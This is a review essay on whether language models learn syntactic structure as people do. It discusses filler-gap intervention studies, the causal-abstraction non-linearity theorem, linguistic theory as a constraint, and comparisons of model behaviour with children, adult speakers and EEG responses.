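| Yes | No | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| No | No | 0.5 | 6.8 |

At the verb, a new construction lowered the score by less than a point, while switching between people and things lowered it by about four. At the filler, both changes had large effects.

Transfer at "the" is better evidence of a shared analysis than the strong transfer at the verb, because at "the" the missing object is still several words away. At the verb, the model has to predict in every construction that no object follows, so its hidden states would probably be similar there even if it had processed the earlier words differently in each construction. Poor transfer to the verb control is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation.

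### Frequency, similarity and clause boundaries

In a second experiment, Boguraev and colleagues trained each direction on a single construction to see which constructions transfer their mechanism to others and which receive it. They expected frequency to matter. In 16,622 sentences from the web, they counted 504 relative clauses, 308 embedded questions, 82 main-clause questions, 20 clefts, 6 pseudo-clefts and 6 topicalizations. Rarer constructions did tend to receive more transfer, and frequent ones had a weak tendency to give more.

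Two constructions were clear exceptions. Topicalization is rare but received little transfer, and relative clauses are the most frequent but transferred little to other constructions. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to a lack of similarity. Transfer was stronger between constructions that shared features, such as the kind of filler or the kind of phrase that contains the clause, and these two share few features with the constructions they would transfer to or from. The researchers conclude that models develop robust mechanisms for frequent constructions and reuse them for rare ones that are similar enough.

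This account is plausible, but the only evidence for it is six frequency counts, and it needs similarity to explain the constructions that don't fit. A proper test would be to train models on text with extra topicalizations and check whether topicalization then receives less and gives more.

The third experiment applied directions from single-clause sentences to sentences with two clauses. The directions worked on the first few words, where a model reading from left to right can't yet tell the two types apart. The effect dropped at the first verb and recovered by the last one. Boguraev and colleagues take this as evidence that transfer across clauses is weak. However, the first verb in a two-clause sentence has to be one like "said", which the single-clause training sentences did not need, so unfamiliar verbs may explain part of the drop.

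They conclude that the models rely on similar representations for different filler–gap constructions, as linguists had long proposed, and that the effects of animacy, frequency and context could motivate changes to linguistic theory. They note that the imperfect transfer could mean either that the models have a noisy version of a clean human rule or that the categories are fuzzy in people too. All the sentences were in English and came from templates.

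The result is good evidence that a learner with no built-in rule for fillers and gaps can develop a partly shared treatment of them. We can infer little from it about whether a child could, because Pythia learned from far more words than a child hears.

### The same test on a child's amount of text

In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) repeated the test on a small model from the BabyLM Challenge, saved at 19 points between 1 million and 100 million words of training. They compared main-clause questions, which children hear constantly, with topicalization, which they almost never hear.

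The score for questions rose from about 0.8 after 1 million words to about 3 after 10 million, and passed 8 at around 50 million. These were the results at 100 million:

| Direction trained on | Tested on | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 10.6 |
| Topicalization | Topicalization | 9.8 |
| Topicalization | Questions | 7.8 |
| Questions | Topicalization | 6.2 |

A model can therefore develop a partly shared mechanism when trained on about as many words as a child encounters. Matching animacy again increased transfer, by about 0.7 points. But at this scale, transfer was stronger from the rare construction to the frequent one. Desai and Nair had predicted the opposite, because they expected rare constructions to rely on what the model learns from frequent ones. The asymmetry disappeared when the model trained for longer.

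Desai and Nair's main conclusion is that the model learns about fillers and gaps more slowly than children do. Children show some sensitivity to them at about 18 months and know them well between the ages of 3 and 5. Desai and Nair estimate that 10 million words corresponds to ages 2 to 5, and the model still showed only weak effects after that much input. They infer that models that only predict the next word need superhuman amounts of input, and that a model of acquisition needs biases specific to language.

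The comparison with children is less secure than the scores. No common scale relates an infant's behaviour in an experiment to a shift in a network's log probabilities, and Desai and Nair took their thresholds for weak and strong effects from tests on Pythia models. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of such interventions, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) complain more generally that most studies use ad hoc evaluations. Desai and Nair also don't report how well the 10-million-word model predicted gaps without any intervention, which would be closer to what psychologists measure in children. If this model is a slow learner, a faster one might need a bias specific to language, or just a better general-purpose design.

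### Any network can match any algorithm

Distributed alignment search, as these studies used it, can only move a hidden state along a line. The definition of causal abstraction also allows a researcher to apply any reversible function to the hidden state, swap some coordinates of the result and then reverse the function. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that nearly any network matches nearly any algorithm for the task if the function can be arbitrarily complex.

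A network that follows the second algorithm from the pairs task, which ignores its own check, shows how this can happen. Geiger and colleagues work through a version of this case. The hidden state has two parts, $D_1$ (whether the first pair matches) and $D_2$ (the final answer), and the output depends only on $D_2$. Now describe the same state with two new variables:

$$B_1 = D_1 \qquad B_2 = 1 \text{ if } D_1 = D_2, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

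This $B_2$ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. In a trial where only the first pair matches, $D_1$ = 1 and $D_2$ = 0, so $B_1$ = 1 and $B_2$ = 0. If we set $B_1$ to 0, keep $B_2$ at 0 and translate back, $D_1$ becomes 0 and $D_2$ has to become 1, because $B_2$ = 0 means that $D_1$ and $D_2$ differ. The answer changes from "no" to "yes", as the three-step algorithm predicts. Changing $D_1$ alone would not have changed the answer, but the translation also changed $D_2$.

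The theorem makes five assumptions:

| Assumption | Is it reasonable for language models? |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable | Yes, since every text is a finite string |
| Every layer gives different inputs different hidden states | Sutter and colleagues prove this for transformers with random parameters, ignoring rounding |
| At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output | It can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice |
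| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a coordinate to spare in each layer | Yes, for most algorithms |
| The network solves the task | Usually, or nobody would be studying how it does so |

It also considers only interventions whose values come from real inputs, as in an interchange intervention. The proof builds the function one layer at a time:

1. Different inputs have different hidden states, so each state determines its input and therefore the correct value of every variable in the algorithm.
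2. Let the function turn each of these states into a new vector in which every single coordinate identifies the state. There are enough real numbers to do this, because the states are countable.
3. Assign one coordinate to each variable. Swapping a coordinate between two inputs now usually gives a combination that no single input produces.
4. The combination still determines what the algorithm would answer after the same swap. Let the reverse function turn it into a hidden state from which the network gives that answer. The third assumption guarantees such states, and there are enough for each combination to have its own.
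5. If nobody swaps anything, the reverse function restores the original state, and the network gives the right answer by the fifth assumption.

The function has become a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, so the theorem covers even absurd algorithms. For example, an algorithm might record whether the subject has an odd number of letters, check that record against the subject, and choose the wrong verb form whenever the two disagree. Any network that met the assumptions and handled agreement correctly would match this algorithm.

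The proof does not show that training can find such a function, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could. On the pairs task, they used a flexible reversible network as the function and got near-perfect accuracy for the three-step algorithm at every layer. Linear functions had done much worse at the last layer. The reversible network also reached over 80% accuracy when the network being studied had random parameters.

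They then turned to sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records which of the two people is giving. Flexible functions matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random parameters, which cannot do the task. The theorem doesn't cover those models, because they break its fifth assumption.

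On the pairs task, training failed for one algorithm, which stores only the first object. Accuracy on new examples stayed near 50%. The function could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million, so it probably lacked the capacity for the table it needed.

### Keeping the function simple

The most common response is to allow only linear functions, as both filler–gap studies did. Geiger and colleagues argue that later parts of a network can easily read information in linear form, so a linear function is more likely to find what the network itself uses. They add that nobody has found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have them. The lack of such findings in large models is weak evidence that none exist, since most researchers have searched only with linear methods.

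An experiment with a known answer makes a better case. Sutter and colleagues trained each network to use one of two algorithms for a logical task, then tested it for both algorithms at the layer where they had placed the variables.

| Function | Accuracy for the algorithm the network uses | Accuracy for the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | about 100% | about 75% or 65%, depending on the network |
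| Flexible | about 100% | about 100% |

The test could identify the network's algorithm only with linear functions. Even then, the wrong algorithm scored up to 75%, so an accuracy of 75% on a real network would mean little without a rival algorithm's score for comparison. Linear methods have also sometimes given above-chance results on random networks. But the same method found almost nothing in Desai and Nair's earliest checkpoint, after 1 million words, so the high scores at later checkpoints must owe something to what the model had learned.

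If a linear search finds nothing, the network may still use the variable in another form. Sutter and colleagues therefore advise researchers to restrict the function only if they have reason to believe that the property is linear in their network. Otherwise, researchers have to balance accuracy against complexity, with no principled way to do so. The debate over how powerful a probe should be ended with a similar unresolved trade-off.

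### Demanding success on new cases

Geiger and colleagues respond differently to the theorem. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the matching function is very complex, because the function in principle lets someone control the network. But they argue that such a match explains little unless it also predicts what the network will do in new cases. For example, a child who judges pairs of shapes and faces by the three-step algorithm should also be able to judge pairs of arrows, but a lookup table gives no such prediction.

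The result depends on how new the test cases are. In the main experiment with Juana and Kristi, the test sentences were new but reused names from training, and flexible functions passed even on random networks. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible function failed on the random network. It still worked perfectly on the trained network, where a linear function also did reasonably well.

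The filler–gap experiments use a demanding version of this test, because a direction learned from questions and clefts has to work on topicalization. There would be no reason to expect that from a memorized table of questions. This reply to the theorem does more than the others to make a positive result unlikely to occur by accident. But it works best together with the restriction to linear functions, because in the experiment with two planted algorithms, flexible functions did well on unseen examples even with the wrong algorithm.

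### Letting linguistic theory choose the variables

Salhan and Voudouris give a third reply in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper for a 2025 NeurIPS workshop. They object that interpretability research risks becoming a search through arbitrary mappings, and propose that linguistic rules determine in advance which variables to look for and which parts of the hidden states may represent them.

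One of their examples, which they present as Turkish, is a rule that turns "n" into the "ng" sound of "sing" before a "g". A model that applies the rule should produce "ng" in "sen+ge" and a plain "n" in "sen+de". If a researcher finds the feature in the hidden states that encodes the rule, switching it off should give a plain "n" in "sen+ge", and switching it on should give "ng" in "sen+de". The first test shows whether the feature is necessary for the change of sound, and the second shows whether it is sufficient.

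Choosing the variables in advance is good practice because it stops a researcher from trying fifty algorithms and reporting the one that fits. But the theorem applies to any algorithm, including one that a linguist wrote down beforehand. The proposal to limit which parts of the hidden states count could get around the theorem, but a phonological rule contains no information about the geometry of a network, so researchers still have to decide how complex the function may be.

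Using the result as evidence for the theory that supplied the variables also risks circularity. The test is not strictly circular, since the predicted change of sound might not occur. But if a researcher tests only one theory's variables, success cannot favour that theory over another whose variables might have worked just as well. In the filler–gap studies, the variable is whether the sentence has a filler, and rival theories of syntax all recognize fillers. The results therefore support a shared treatment of the constructions over separate mechanisms for each, but they don't help to choose between theories that agree on a shared treatment.

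A fairer test would use the same kind of function, training sentences and new constructions for each theory's variables. It would also include some variables that no linguist would defend. If those variables did nearly as well, a theory's success would be weak evidence for it.

A theory also implies that some differences should not matter, and researchers can test this without assuming that the theory is right. Boguraev and colleagues varied animacy because it changes the filler from "who" to "what" but should not change the sentence's structure. The usual account of these constructions does not predict the large drop in transfer they found when animacy differed.

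## Checking the result against speakers

An intervention can show that a language model uses some piece of structure when it predicts the next word. Because the whole experiment takes place inside the model, showing that people use the same structure requires further evidence that connects the model to speakers.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that this connection usually matters more than seeing inside the model. She calls a lack of evidence for it link uncertainty. Inner details often make no difference. For example, a program can compute 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 by keeping a running product, or by postponing every multiplication until it has counted down to 1. A climate scientist whose model needs the answer doesn't need to know which method the program uses. Likewise, Schelling's model of how segregation could arise works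 equally well on a chessboard, a Go board or a computer. But for many years there was no evidence that people's preferences about their neighbours affect where they move, until limited evidence appeared in the early 1990s.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

| Network | Evidence connecting it to its target |
|---|---|
| Tells melanomas from harmless moles in photographs | Strong. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer |
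| Predicts diseases from medical records | Mixed. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups, which suggests that it partly tracks doctors' decisions |
| Guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs | Weak. Its makers offered it as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but it also responds to grooming and to how people pose |

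Given five photographs of each person, the third network correctly identified which of two people was gay 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Yet it gives little insight into the origins of sexual orientation, while the first network helps doctors understand skin lesions. Since the networks are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that opacity can't explain the difference.

In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) replies that Sullivan overstates how much such models explain. Jensen argues that the models already have an empirical basis but that we don't know the causal mechanism behind the patterns they find. Another objection is that the link can't be fully separated from the opacity, because a researcher has to find out something about the third network to tell whether it responds to grooming or to the shape of the face. Sullivan has since partly accommodated this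 objection by writing that a model's inner details matter less than the higher-level features it relies on.

The objection is more serious for claims about learned structure than for diagnosing moles. A doctor can use the melanoma network without knowing what its hidden states contain, but someone who claims that speakers represent phrases the way a network does has to know how the network represents them. It is unclear how much the attention weights in the neural grammar of Kuncoro and colleagues matter to the grammar, and no evidence connects the weights to speakers. Probes and interventions can help only with the first problem.

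### Why a match is weak evidence of a shared mechanism

The most obvious way to make the connection is to show that a network's output resembles human behaviour or brain activity. The argument then runs:

1. If the network processed sentences as people do, it would match the human data.
2. It matches the human data.
3. Therefore, it processes sentences as people do.

Guest and Martin objected in 2023 that this kind of reasoning is invalid because it affirms the consequent, like concluding from wet grass that it rained. The two programs for multiplying the numbers from 1 to 7 both give 5,040, and they agree for every other starting number too, so no number of matching answers could show which method a program uses. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, makes a similar point about machine learning in science generally, especially where the data are complex and indirect.

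The commentators Resnik and Nair and Phillips frame the objection using vision scientist David Marr's three levels: what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. Matching behaviour is evidence about the first level but does not settle the other two. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald answer partly by citing recent work that found unexpected similarities between the transformer's design and theories of working memory in sentence processing. These similarities are the right kind of evidence, but their strength depends on how good the theories of memory are.

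A better argument looks for something on which the mechanisms disagree. The program that postpones its multiplications has to remember all of them, so it needs more memory for larger numbers, while the program with a running product does not. Measuring memory use would therefore tell them apart. The argument becomes:

1. If people used the rival mechanism, they would not show effect *E*.
2. They show effect *E*.
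3. Therefore, they do not use the rival mechanism.

This argument is valid, but it only eliminates a rival, and a third mechanism might also produce *E*. In practice, hypotheses also seldom rule an effect out completely, so the rival only becomes less probable. Bowers and colleagues have called for severe tests of neural networks as models of the mind, meaning tests that a claim would probably fail if it were false.

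### Language models as animal models

Findings in mice suggest to biologists what to look for in people, though biologists don't treat a mouse as a theory of a human being. Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, propose using language models in the same way. The model's mechanism need not resemble a child's, because the evidence about children comes from a later experiment on children.

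They applied the idea to the English dative alternation. "Mikaylah gave a treat to Luna" is the prepositional pattern, and "Mikaylah gave Luna a treat" is the double-object pattern. Children who hear a new verb in one pattern often extend it to the other, but some verbs resist, as in "I donated the library the book". Misra and Kim wanted to know how the sentence in which a learner first meets a verb affects whether the learner extends it. Their procedure was to:

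1. train small transformers on 4.2 million words of speech to children, using five random seeds;
2. add an invented verb, "pilked", represented by a random vector;
3. show the model "pilked" in a single sentence after a line of context, and adjust only that verb's vector;
4. measure how probable the model makes real sentences in the other pattern, with "pilked" substituted for their verbs.

They varied whether the thing given and the recipient were pronouns, were alive, were definite and had already come up, as well as their lengths. This produced 36,288 examples. Before looking for anything new, Misra and Kim checked whether the models reproduced three findings about children:

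| Finding in children | Estimated effect in the models (log probability per token) |
|---|---|
| They extend verbs from the double-object to the prepositional pattern more readily than the reverse | Same direction, 0.31 |
| They understand a verb in the double-object pattern better after hearing it in the prepositional pattern than after hearing it in the double-object pattern | Same direction, 0.77 |
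| When they learn from the double-object pattern, it makes no difference whether the thing given is alive | No significant difference, 0.09 |

The second match is the most impressive, because one would expect a learner to do best with the pattern it had just seen, and both conditions used the same test sentences. In the first match, the two directions used different test sentences, so part of the effect may reflect how predictable those sentences already were. The third match is the absence of an effect, which an insensitive measure would also produce.

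The new result concerns word order. English speakers tend to put pronouns, short phrases and previously mentioned things first. Misra and Kim scored each example on how well it followed these tendencies, adding points if the recipient was alive and the thing given was not. "Laura pilked her a box with blocks" scores about 10, while "Mark pilked a cup with water her" scores about −2. The models extended the verb more readily after high-scoring examples, and this scoring method predicted their behaviour better than 127 alternatives did. The first phrase after the verb had about three times as much effect as the second.

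One explanation is preemption. A learner who hears "pilked a ball with stars to me", where "pilked me a ball with stars" would sound more natural, may infer that the verb does not allow the second pattern. But low-scoring examples are odd sentences, and a model might learn a poor vector for the verb from any odd sentence. Testing "pilked" in the pattern the model had already seen would help to distinguish these explanations. A poor vector would probably make the verb less probable in both patterns, whereas preemption should make it less probable only in the unseen one.

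Misra and Kim derive two predictions about children. Children should extend a new verb more readily after a high-scoring example, and the first phrase after the verb should matter more than the second. Both are still untested, but Misra and Kim outline experiments, including some in which a child hears the verb in the new pattern and chooses between two scenes. A positive result would distinguish between some theories. For example, an earlier Bayesian learner that Misra and Kim describe uses only how often verbs occur in each pattern, so it would predict no difference between a natural and an odd example of the same pattern.

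Psychologists have also tested some other predictions from networks on people. Misra and Kim quote Jeff Elman, a pioneer of recurrent networks, recalling that a 1982 model by Rumelhart and McClelland did several unexpected things, and that human subjects then did the same. More recently, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues ran a human study that supported predictions Portelance and colleagues had drawn from networks. Kim and Smolensky ran experiments on people prompted by Kim and Linzen's findings. Misra and Kim know of no earlier study that set out to generate hypotheses in this way about how children acquire language.

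Some simulations have no direct human equivalent. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings Revisited* trained models on about as much language as a child hears and found that removing syntactic information harmed their representations of verbs more than removing information about which words occur together. Raising a child on either kind of input would be unethical, so applying the result to children requires a milder experiment whose outcome could contradict it.

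### Giving people and models the same task

Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, told people and language models that John, who has a special way of speaking, says "She had" for "She had an idea", and asked what he would say for "We put some orders together". The example removes a whole phrase, "an idea", but it also fits other rules, such as removing the last two words. The answer "We put together" removes a phrase, "some orders", while "We put some" removes the last two words, which do not form a phrase.

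In the first experiment, 30 native speakers each of English and Chinese answered 24 such questions, and ChatGPT answered 7,200 in each language. People and ChatGPT both removed complete phrases more often than chance would predict. On a separate set of sentences with the same structure in both languages, they did so at these rates:

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 97% |
| ChatGPT | 87% | 43% |

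ChatGPT's 43% in Chinese is above chance but far from the human rate, so it resembles human speakers much less closely in Chinese than in the other language.

The choice of phrase is better evidence than the overall rate. When the sentence contained a phrase like "for the future", both people and ChatGPT tended to remove the whole phrase in English but only the equivalent of "the future" in Chinese. Native Chinese speakers followed the English tendency when they did the task in English. A general preference for removing phrases would not explain the difference between the languages.

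Liu and colleagues also used the answers to reconstruct trees. They paired each test sentence with many different examples and looked for the tree whose groups matched the most removed strings. Suppose people remove "the cat" from "John found the cat" 53% of the time, "found the cat" 44% and "John found" 3%. A tree that groups "the cat" and "found the cat" accounts for 97% of the answers, and one that groups "the cat" and "John found" accounts for 56%. The best trees accounted for about 80% of the answers from both people and ChatGPT, and they agreed with the treebank's trees better than chance.

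Liu and colleagues trained a rival model, an LSTM, on the task alone, with information about individual words and their positions. It needed about 50 examples to remove phrases as often as people did after one. The *Peer Review File* for the version published in 2025 also describes a test of GPT-2, which preferred the same rule in both languages even after 3,000 training examples. These results are evidence against explanations based on simple learners that pick up the task from scratch, but they leave several other explanations open.

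The referees raised three objections. The first is that the answers might reflect links between words instead of phrases. The researchers responded by broadening their claim to cover tree structures of either kind, since a phrase usually corresponds to a cluster of linked words. The second is that ChatGPT might have seen the test sentences or their annotations in training, so the researchers tested meaningless sentences such as "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval". ChatGPT still removed phrases more often than other strings, although it also refused to answer more often. The third is that people might have relied on grammar lessons from school, in which case their answers would be weak evidence of how they normally understand sentences. This objection is harder to dismiss, though testing children too young for such lessons would help address it.

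Familiar word combinations could also explain the result. People and ChatGPT partly agreed on which sentences to treat as exceptions to the usual rule, and both were more likely to keep a verb and preposition together if the pair is common, like "look at". A reader commenting on Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025) suggested that the whole task could be solved by removing whichever string seems most like a chunk. Such strings would often be phrases, but choosing them would not require a tree for the whole sentence.

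Even if people and models both use trees, the study compares only their behaviour, so it doesn't show where the model's tree is. A researcher could look for it in an open model by changing the hidden states from which a probe recovers phrases and checking whether the model then removes different words. If it did, the structure the probe found would at least contribute to the behaviour the model shares with people.

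### Predicting brain activity from parsing steps

A third approach compares a model with people as they process a sentence. In *Finding Syntax in Human Encephalography with Beam Search*, Hale, Dyer and colleagues (2018) used a recurrent neural network grammar, the kind of model in which Kuncoro and colleagues looked for phrase heads. They tried to predict people's responses to ordinary text, measured with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp.

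The grammar works through a sentence word by word, keeping only the most probable partial trees, a method called beam search. This gives several measures of how difficult each word should be. One is the number of actions the parser takes, such as opening or closing a phrase. Another is surprisal, which is higher for less expected words:

$$-\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the current word. Its estimated probability under the grammar is the total probability of the partial trees after the word arrives, divided by the total before. If the total falls from 0.004 to 0.0001, the word's probability is 1/40 and its surprisal is 5.3 bits.

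Hale and colleagues then tested whether the EEG signal rose or fell with these measures. They found an early peak and a later one resembling the P600, a response that often accompanies grammatical difficulty and occurs about 600 milliseconds after a word. A neural language model without syntax produced no reliable effects. By comparing models, they attributed the early peak to composition, the step that combines the parts of a finished phrase into one vector.

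This is close to the valid argument above, because the rival model does not make the same prediction. If people's brains tracked only what the plain language model tracks, adding the composition step should not have improved the predictions. The direct comparisons between models are the stronger evidence, because an effect can be reliable for one model and unreliable for another even when the two effects are similar in size. There are still other possible explanations. For instance, speakers often pause at the end of a phrase, so a measure of finished phrases could be predicting the brain's response to the sound of the voice.

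The result also provides little evidence about structure that a network discovers on its own, since grammars of this kind normally learn from hand-drawn trees. It does not test the claim about phrase heads either. A researcher could test that claim by fixing the weight on the verb in one grammar and on the object in another, then comparing how well each predicts the EEG. If the verb grammar predicted it clearly better, that would suggest that the heavy weight on objects was a peculiarity of the network.

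Later work has used structure that a network learned from plain text. In *Finding structure during incremental speech comprehension*, Lyu, Marslen-Wilson and colleagues played people 60 sets of spoken sentences that are briefly ambiguous, like "The horse raced past the barn fell". Until "fell", the horse could be racing or someone could be racing it. The two main sentences in each set differ only in whether the first verb normally takes an object, which limits what else could explain a difference in brain activity. The researchers also gave the sentences to BERT one word at a time and extracted a representation of their structure at each step. This let them compare brain activity with an interpretation that changes as the sentence unfolds, instead of with a parse tree of the whole sentence.

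In the conference abstract *Tree-like neural codes for syntax in the human brain*, Orhan, Dehaene and Cohen (2026) note that the best current predictions of brain responses to language come from representations that nobody can interpret. Such predictions show that something in the model's hidden states corresponds to something in the brain, but what they share could be meaning, word frequency or topic, and need not include a parse tree.

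### When models and people differ

A mismatch between people and the network can be more informative than a match. If a shared mechanism would produce an effect in both, and a fair test finds the effect only in people, then they do not fully share the mechanism.

Many linguists believe that "who" in a long sentence is linked to its gap through the edge of each clause in between. People seem to find the gap easier to process when there is such an edge. For example, "the manager who the consultant claimed that the plan had pleased" should be easier than "the manager who the consultant's claim about the plan had pleased". *Successive-cyclic movement in humans and neural language models* compared three language models with established human results and found that the models did not show this advantage. So even if Boguraev and colleagues are right that a model handles questions and clefts with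 partly shared machinery, people may use a step that the model lacks. The comparison covered only English and these three models, so other networks might still show the effect.

People sometimes make agreement mistakes such as "The key to the cabinets are", and they make them more often in some structures than in others. *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* reports that extra training in syntax did not make neural networks' mistakes more human-like on the contrasts most closely tied to syntax. The extra training taught some networks to label each word with the way it combines with its neighbours, as well as to predict the next word. When the researchers removed the information needed for labelling, the networks became much worse at predicting words, including those without the extra training. The networks evidently contained syntactic information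 and relied on it, but still made different mistakes from people.
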